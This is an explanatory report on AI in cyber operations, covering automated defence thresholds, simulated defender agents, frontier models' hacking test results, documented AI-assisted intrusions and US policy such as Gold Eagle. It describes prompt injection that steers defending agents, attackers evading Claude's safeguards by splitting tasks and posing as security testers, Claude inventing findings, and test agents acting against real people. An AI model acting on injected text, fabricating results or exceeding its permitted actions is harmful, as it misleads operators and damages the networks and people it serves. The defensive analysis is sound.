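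How sure the system needs to be depends on what it is about to do. Let p be the probability that an intruder controls the machine, H the net harm that acting would prevent if so, and C the cost of acting if not. Acting is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

An alert takes an analyst a few minutes to check. If a missed intrusion does a thousand times as much harm as losing those minutes, the system should raise an alert whenever the probability of an intrusion is above about 0.1%, so a detector whose alerts are right 1% of the time is still useful. Wrongly isolating an office laptop might do a twentieth of the harm that isolation could prevent, which puts the threshold at about 5%. Wrongly disconnecting a hospital server that nurses need for drug doses, or a computer that engineers use to control part of a power grid, might do four times the harm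 that isolation could prevent, which would raise the threshold to 80%.

These ratios are invented. The harm from an intrusion, H, is also often greater in a hospital. If an attacker is about to encrypt every patient record, H rises and the threshold falls. But the system needs information about what each machine does, which often isn't in the logs.

The threshold for automating an action is lower when the action is narrower, because mistakes do less damage. The agents in *PocketAgents* (2026) could only block traffic to a particular address and port. In the trials where they did so, the first block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, and they blocked only the attacker's server. Every trial included an attack, however, so the results cannot show how often the agents would block harmless traffic when there is no attack.

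### Removal and recovery

After containing an intrusion, defenders have to delete the attacker's programs, close every way back in, replace stolen passwords, patch the original flaw and restore what the attacker damaged. Models can write patches, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed, and can also write the commands that restore a system from a backup, as Dijk and colleagues describe. People still have to check that the intruder has gone and that the affected hospital or factory can work normally again.

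In Wang and colleagues' test, the models only had to write a clean-up plan, and they did worse at this than at finding the problems. Opus 4.7 scored 65.7% for clean-up, while GPT-5.5 scored 36.0% for clean-up and 70.7% for detection. The models usually got the first steps right, such as stopping a malicious program or deleting its file, but left out less obvious ones, such as changing leaked passwords or checking that the service still worked. A partial clean-up can be worse than none if it leads the owner to believe the danger is over.

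*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports a language-model agent whose plans led to recovery 23% faster than those of the models it was compared with. The recovery times were calculated, and the researchers want more realistic estimates of how long each action takes.

### Experiments with autonomous defenders

Defence agencies have also funded a different kind of defender, which is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) in a simulated network. According to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), British, American and Canadian defence research bodies formalised a joint effort on AI and cybersecurity in 2024.

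Researchers mostly compare these defenders on the CAGE Challenges, a series of simulated contests against scripted attackers. The first two involved a small office network and the third a group of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). The contests were very simple. The network in the second had 13 machines, and the defender received four bits of information about each, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winning entry in an early round lost fewer than ten points on average against each of three attackers, one of which did nothing, even in 100-step games. It would have lost ten points per step if it had lost control of the key server.

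The fourth challenge has five cooperating defenders and a larger network, but Rice and colleagues found that its scores are a poor guide to how well a defender performs. When they replaced the standard attacker with one that focused on doing damage, the two leading defenders lost about six times as many points. One of these, KEEP, often rebuilt machines unnecessarily, and only 45.6% of its rebuilds were correct by its own criterion. A simple rule-based defender was right 65.2% of the time and recovered more machines, yet scored 333 points lower. Almost all of that gap came from a quirk in the simulator, which deducts points for a rebuild order even when it discards the order because the defender is still busy.

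Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained this way that responds to intrusions on a working network. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) give some reasons in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*. In the simulators, the defender can see the whole network, while real defenders get partial, noisy and late information. Most of these agents also have a fixed number of inputs and actions, so they need retraining for each new network.

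DARPA's CASTLE programme aims to build realistic networks in which to train defenders, but its web page gives no results. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) says that companies building autonomous defence agents must also show that they work on part of a real network.

NATO tested a prototype autonomous defence agent alongside people at its 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia. Six teams competed while monitoring simulated local power grids, and the organisers gave the agent to three of them, chosen at random. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) measured how long each team's systems stayed up. Its summary reports no gain from the agent and says that the agent's automated responses and interaction with operators need work. With three teams in each group, the test could have revealed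 only a very large benefit.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) set an attacking agent against language-model defenders on practice networks. Some of the researchers are from a company that makes security AI. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 targets when nobody defended, and none when the defenders controlled every machine. But the defenders achieved this by blocking so much network traffic that every server became unreachable. The test counted only captured targets, so it did not penalise the defenders for making the network unusable. In another run, a defender locked itself out of the server it was protecting.

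The defenders also had advantages that a national system might lack, including full documentation of the network and the administrators' passwords. In a harder exercise modelled on a company, a defender using a frontier model reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. A defender using a smaller model detected the attacker sooner but failed to change the stolen passwords, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

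### Misleading the defending agent

A defending agent has to read what the intruder leaves behind, including emails, file names and log entries, and the intruder can hide instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. Dotterrer and colleagues call it the foremost unsolved problem in the security of frontier models, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it examines as one stream of text. They cite a 2025 study in which researchers, some from leading AI companies, defeated 12 published defences with success rates above 90%.

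Barnes measured how often planted text influenced the four models' actions. Crude instructions rarely worked, but text that fitted its surroundings, such as a plausible note in a security email, steered the models in 15–25% of episodes. An intruder could use such text to escape notice or to make the agent isolate a healthy server. The more power the agent has, the more damage an intruder could make it do.

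The most reliable defence is to limit what a misled agent can do. Banstola and colleagues gave their agent a fixed set of read-only tools, so tricking it would waste an investigation but change nothing on the network. They also attached screenshots, taken directly from the original sources, that the model could not alter. Analysts, who had barely used the agent before, used it far more after this change.

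A read-only agent cannot contain an attack. An agent that can do so needs checks outside the model, such as a rule that it may isolate a server only after seeing evidence from a source the intruder cannot write to. Barnes's results suggest that models will not reliably consult such evidence unless forced to. The models tested had looked at trusted evidence about the target before only 38–54% of their containment actions. *PocketAgents* puts a validation step between the model's decision and the network. A check like this can stop an action that breaks a rule, but it will let through a wrong action that looks legitimate.

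### Acting on networks the state does not own

A government can install a response agent on its own computers, but many of the hospitals, power companies and telephone networks it wants to protect belong to others. Breaking into a private computer is generally a crime even when the purpose is to help, and better AI does not change this. Dotterrer and colleagues note that recent US presidents have issued orders encouraging the use of AI to defend critical infrastructure, but that the orders created no new legal authority for using AI in cyber operations.

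Courts can sometimes authorise a government to act on computers it doesn't own. In April 2021 a US federal court let the FBI enter hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers, without asking their owners first, to delete back doors that hackers had left. The permission was narrow. The FBI removed particular files whose locations it already knew, and did not patch the servers or look for other malicious software. An AI agent investigating an unfamiliar intrusion would have to search much more widely, so it would need much broader permission.

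The simpler legal basis is the owner's consent. The state would need it in advance, because an agent that acts within a minute cannot wait for a company's lawyers to review its actions. An agreement could specify which machines the agent may access, what actions it may take, and who pays if it disconnects the wrong machine. It would also have to cover data, since an agent that watches a hospital's network may see patients' information. Dotterrer and colleagues find no existing rules that settle how to protect what such agents collect on civilian systems.

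Much of that difficulty goes away if the owner runs the agent and the state supplies only warnings, tools and advice. Banstola and colleagues ran their agent on a single computer inside the university, so no sensitive data left the network. Britain's NCSC already leaves most of the work to owners. Its 2026 guidance, which Digital Watch summarises in *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, tells organisations to assume that intruders are already inside, to monitor their own systems and to keep a strong response plan. However, this means the state can act only as fast as the owner does, and small organisations may have nobody on duty at night. These organisations could authorise an agent to block single addresses on its own but require a person's approval before it disconnects a ward or a substation.

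## What can current AI models do in tests and in real intrusions?

By late 2026 the strongest AI models could take over a well-secured test network without human help. The best evidence comes from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts in November. The real intrusions that companies and governments have described are less impressive. People chose the targets, the methods were mostly familiar, and in the best-documented campaign most of the attempts failed.

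### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. AISI planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for the model to find. Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra defeated, has stronger security controls and no planted path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

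| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same.

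AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public would not get the same results with these models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its times, and possibly its perfect record, therefore make it look somewhat more capable than it is.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this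 level for Astra, which it had not yet released. AISI said its results supported the rating. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion, because it tests a whole attack rather than the search for zero-days in widely used products.

Models improved very fast over the year. AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. In March 2026 the NCSC reported on 18 months of progress in such tests. Each attempt cost about £65, and no model had yet completed all 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do so, in April.

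At that time Mythos Preview still failed on "Cooling Tower", a range with the kind of computers that run industrial equipment, although AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks in general. AISI found that by May a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A government that tests a model only at launch could therefore underestimate how capable the version available to users will be a month later.

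### Flaws in real software

Tests on real products show a smaller jump. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, gives them real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some of its challenges require finding a new vulnerability, and others require a working attack on a known one. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

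Project Glasswing is the largest known search of real software by an AI model. Under the project, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defence. At the launch in April, Anthropic (2026) said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The US National Security Agency reportedly uses the model too.

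Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. This is the firmest number from the project because the browser's own maker accepted and repaired the flaws. The update also gives a total of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws after about a month of work with some 50 partners. Anthropic did not say how many of these a second reviewer had confirmed or how many the partners had repaired.

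It did give such figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people so far | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

The assessors, most of them from six outside security firms, rejected only 9% of the reports as false, a far lower rate than for the static analysers described earlier. But they also judged many of the real flaws less serious than the model had, so they confirmed its rating in 62% of cases. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 reports and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection is sound only if the unassessed reports are about as accurate as the assessed ones. Maintainers had asked to receive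 some of the 530 reported flaws unchecked, so the severity of those is still the model's own estimate.

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The library's makers have patched the flaw.

Only 14% of the reported serious flaws had a patch by late May. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, because most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before publication, and it suspected that some had fixed flaws without announcing it. Part of the delay came from overloaded maintainers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. When Anthropic later expanded the project, it said it would gradually shift its support from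 finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview, but a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 days before the Chinese company was due to publish the model's weights in July 2026.

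One of their tests, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit. The first milestones are reaching the faulty code and causing a crash. The last is arbitrary code execution, which means running any program the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

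On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Because ten attempts is a small sample, one success is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%, and six successes with a rate between 26% and 88%. The average step reached is therefore better evidence of a gap.

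The testers disabled the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison therefore shows which models are more capable, but it exaggerates the advantage an ordinary criminal would get from a closed model, whose safeguards may block the request.

OpenAI reports that its closed model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one answer. But an attacker needs many answers to carry out a real intrusion, and a company that notices the attempts can close the account.

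The July results are already out of date for both the leading models and open-weight ones. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

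Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared. That fits AISI's July estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027.

### What the test networks leave out

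An attacker in The Last Ones starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI acknowledges that nobody defends the network, no security software interferes, and the attacker is not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has stronger controls but also has no defenders.

Defenders who react can make a large difference, because an intruder has to get through many steps without one of them leading to expulsion. Suppose that each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is then

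0.95³² ≈ 19%

At a 10% detection rate per step, it falls to about 3%. These detection rates are invented, and a skilled attacker could choose steps that are harder to detect. The defending agents that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested could stop an attacker completely, but only by making the network unusable.

A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can cheaply try many targets. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, an attacker who succeeded against one company in 20 would pay about $3,400 in model usage for each success. This estimate excludes the cost of people and rented servers, as well as the risk of exposure, and assumes failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

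Many real networks are also easier targets than Zero Energy. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In a similar incident at AISI, test agents with internet access acted against real people, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

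### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group of its customers was using Claude Code to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

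The attackers built a program that split each intrusion into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source security-testing tools, so the new part was how the program coordinated them.

People picked the targets and approved the moves from surveying a network to attacking it, from stealing passwords to using them, and from finding data to taking it. Claude did most of the work in between. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

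Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. The share depends on what one counts. People account for only about 3–5% of the time in Anthropic's worked examples, but they decided whom the group attacked and what it stole.

Claude also hindered the attackers by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For instance, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but Claude has since improved over several generations.

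Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, but published no evidence for the attribution. As the provider, Anthropic could see the accounts and every request, so it knew far more than any outsider about what the model did. It knew much less about who was paying the operators or receiving the stolen data.

### The attack on Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream announced that it had recovered the complete working files of a team of AI agents that had attacked an Asian government for four days. The Financial Times identified the victim as Taiwan, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the next day that its agencies had been attacked in July. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that the agents took personnel records from the justice ministry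 and scanned the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities.

In an attack on Taiwan, autonomous AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to Liu in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. Paganini writes in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (2026) that the operators had assembled the system from publicly available agents, and that it changed tactics by itself when it hit an obstacle.

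Several outlets called this the first fully autonomous attack on a government, but the ministry described it as a mixture of manual work and help from agents such as Open Claw. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, agreed that a capable person must have chosen the victim and set the objective. The press and ministry accounts are compatible if the agents worked alone for long stretches within a plan people had made, much as Claude did in 2025.

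Neither Dream nor the ministry has publicly blamed China. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas, as Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* also reports. China is suspected partly because, as Paganini notes, the operators wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. This suggests a mainland operator, but the choice of script is easy to fake and does not show whether the operator was a state agency, a contractor or a criminal. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders cannot check the rest of the evidence.

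If the attack took place at the start of July, as Paganini reports, more than two weeks passed before Taiwan's cybersecurity institute issued its first alerts on 20 July.

### Russian, Iranian and North Korean cases

The known Russian and Iranian cases involve much less autonomy. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used an open-weight Chinese model to write commands for collecting files from infected government computers. CERT-UA could examine the malware directly, and it linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. The model contributed little, since a programmer could have written the same commands in advance.

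In November 2025 Google reported that an Iranian espionage group had used its Gemini model to help develop malicious software. While asking for help with a script, the group pasted in the address of its own control server and an encryption key, and Google used these to disrupt its operations. Google, like Anthropic, found the evidence in its customers' requests. No provider sees the requests when a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, so the cases that providers detect probably make up a shrinking share of what states do.

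As far as public accounts show, the AI involved in North Korea's best-known case belonged to the victim. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. According to Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months, which included using sham job interviews and hijacking one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft is therefore poor evidence of how well AI models carry out attacks, but it shows that attackers can get into a company's systems through an AI tool that has access to them.

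Groups with no known state backing can use similar methods. A group that Trend Micro calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 used an AI agent to help compromise six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026. The agent helped with steps from the first break-in to moving between machines. The evidence is unusually direct because the group's conversations with the agent leaked.

### What defenders are seeing now

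For most of 2026, defenders saw a surge in patches without a matching surge in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that this was still the case in early November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI-assisted attacks could rise without a matching rise in total attacks, because attackers may be using AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway.

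The NCSC traced the rise in AI-driven attacks to free programs that coordinate attacking agents, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These programs were written for authorised security testing. The most prominent is Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the agents had no tools a typical attacker would lack. The agents made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper, and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

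These agents are also noisy, so a watchful defender can easily detect them. The NCSC said that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, but warned that future versions might be quieter. Its account is consistent with the gap between the tests and the known intrusions, since thorough searching works well on an unwatched network but exposes the intruder if defenders are monitoring it. However, the NCSC described only attacks that victims noticed, and a state with a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would have good reason to train it for stealth.

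## What has the United States built for defence and attack?

The strongest AI models come from American companies, so the US government can access them more easily than any other state can. In 2026 it set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to get software flaws found by AI repaired. Its military and intelligence agencies also began adapting commercial models for work against foreign networks. Official documents outline the clearinghouse, but the government does not appear to have published any results from it. Public information about the offensive work comes from a few officials' remarks, contract values and anonymous sources.

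### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Pentagon 30 days to start prioritising the defence of its own networks. It also gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber agency, 30 days to issue directives protecting other federal networks. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and similar operators obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

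The order gave the Treasury the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to take part. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the findings, and organise repairs. The Treasury had to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which itself uses flaws for spying. Separate US rules govern which flaws agencies may keep secret.

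An executive order cannot provide new funding, so this one told the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI systems to detect vulnerabilities. It made no similar provision for the people who write and test patches, although they are now scarcer than the means of finding flaws.

### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Pentagon.

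If an AI company's model finds the missing check in the image library from the earlier example, along with several hundred flaws in other projects, the company can send them all to Gold Eagle. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle checks such reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, an existing platform run by CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. Someone reporting a single flaw in the ordinary way still goes straight to VINCE.

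Checking reports and removing duplicates should mean that when five companies' models find the same missing check, the volunteer who maintains the library gets one confirmed report instead of five unconfirmed ones. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws, and that engineers from government and industry would sort the incoming reports and fix the flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials have not explained how the checking works. They could require a file that makes the program fail, as the AI Cyber Challenge did, or accept a model's judgement that the code looks wrong.

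Gold Eagle then has to decide which flaws are most urgent. The government has not published its method, but a CISA directive issued after the order encourages federal civilian agencies to prioritise their own repairs by demonstrable risk and by how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. By this standard, the flaw in the image library would rank high if hospitals use the library to open files from strangers, and low if it only opens files that the program itself created.

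Finally, the volunteer who receives the report writes or approves a patch, and the owners of affected products install it. Gold Eagle is supposed to get validated information to software makers, federal agencies and infrastructure operators faster. In July its administrators were still building a way to share details of unpatched flaws without leaking them.

The clearinghouse cannot force the volunteer to write the patch or a hospital to install it. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists details the announcement left out, including who takes part, how the programme chooses software to test, how long participants keep findings to themselves, and whether software makers or operators commit to anything.

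### Would it help?

Much of the criticism is that a voluntary programme can't do everything the launch announcement promised. The order calls for coordinated scanning, so that several teams don't waste effort on the same software. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside the programme will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. Moussouris thought coordinating the government's own scanning was a more realistic goal.

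In August, CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly than the White House had in July, as software for sorting reports and a supplement to the work that companies and volunteers already do. That partly answers the complaint that the programme duplicates several private efforts. The Linux Foundation runs one called Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard runs another, Athena, with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, as Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in.

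Experts disagree about how useful the checking would be. Moussouris said that confirming reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would have "real value" if the government did it well. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought worries about false reports were somewhat outdated, because companies have become much better at filtering the output of models like Mythos.

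Anthropic's scan of open-source projects supports Lorenc on this point. Human assessors found few false reports, but they often rated real flaws as less serious than the model had. If Gold Eagle receives reports of similar quality, it will save maintainers more time by ranking flaws correctly than by removing false reports.

Staffing may be a bigger problem. Moussouris said that CERT/CC does not have the money for enough analysts, and that reports could wait weeks or months. Even a small shortage can cause such delays. CERT/CC's caseload under the programme is not public, but in an invented example where analysts can close 100 cases a week and 120 arrive, they will be 520 cases behind after six months, and each new report will wait more than five weeks. Carnegie Mellon plans to have software analyse and rank the reports before they reach the analysts, which would help. But if CERT/CC speeds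 up and the maintainers don't, reports will wait with the maintainers instead, who were already behind in May.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called open-source developers "important partners", and officials say that government and industry engineers will help with fixes. This could help volunteers who lack the time to fix a confirmed flaw, but the administration has not yet said how many engineers are involved or which projects they are helping.

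A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. An intruder who got into VINCE could steal details of flaws in many products at once, without breaking into each company that makes them. The government can reduce this risk by limiting who sees each report and deleting details once a patch is out, but some risk will remain as long as the flaws are stored in one place.

Critics also question why the Treasury is in charge. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which gives the department a natural connection. But Moussouris pointed out that researchers and maintainers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, not with the Treasury. Stamos would prefer to restore CISA, which lost many staff and partnerships under Trump. According to CISA's fact sheet of 14 August, the agency helps run the clearinghouse.

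Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate, because a firm that reports an unpatched flaw in its own product may face lawsuits or questions from regulators. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes a former federal security chief, Shane Barney, who wants clearer legal protection for companies that report flaws. The existing protection comes from a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. As of early September, Congress had not extended it. At the launch, a senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

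Since August, the government does not appear to have said how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were real or how many led to patches. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The clearest later change is at CISA, which ended its weekly lists of new vulnerabilities in September to focus on helping companies sort through AI-generated bug reports (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). This change is not evidence that software is getting patched faster.

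### The NSA as tester and customer

Executive Order 14409 also gave the NSA the lead role in judging how well AI models can hack. The agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using secret tests that it develops with the Treasury and CISA. Developers may then choose to give the government early access to those models. The order expressly rules out requiring developers to get a licence or approval before release.

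An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days of early access. Trump refused to sign it, saying it might slow American companies down, and the final order allows up to 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

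Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", although Breaking Defense describes this as access before publication. The NSA could therefore have a model weeks before the banks and software makers that would use it to repair their products. The terms it agrees with each developer determine whether it could use the model for spying in that time. The order requires restrictions on use, but the agreements are not public.

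Companies can choose whether to join the programme, but they cannot opt out of the classification. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order attaches no legal duty to the classification, so the practical harm to a company is small for now. It could grow if a later rule, such as one on exports, used the same list.

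Software makers and foreign governments will learn less about what new American models can do if the NSA's secret tests largely replace those run by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Before the order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. CAISI had been publishing its findings, but a June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that officials had told it to stop. A joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still appeared in July.

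Later that summer the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean several things. The agency might use a model on the company's servers, run a copy on its own classified network, or only borrow one for security tests. Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model, so his remark is weak evidence of what access the agency already has.

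The White House has told developers that the testing programme will not cover open-weight models. The NSA loses little as a user, because it can download these models once they are released. The exclusion is a more serious problem for safety, because nobody can recall an open-weight model if later tests reveal a problem.

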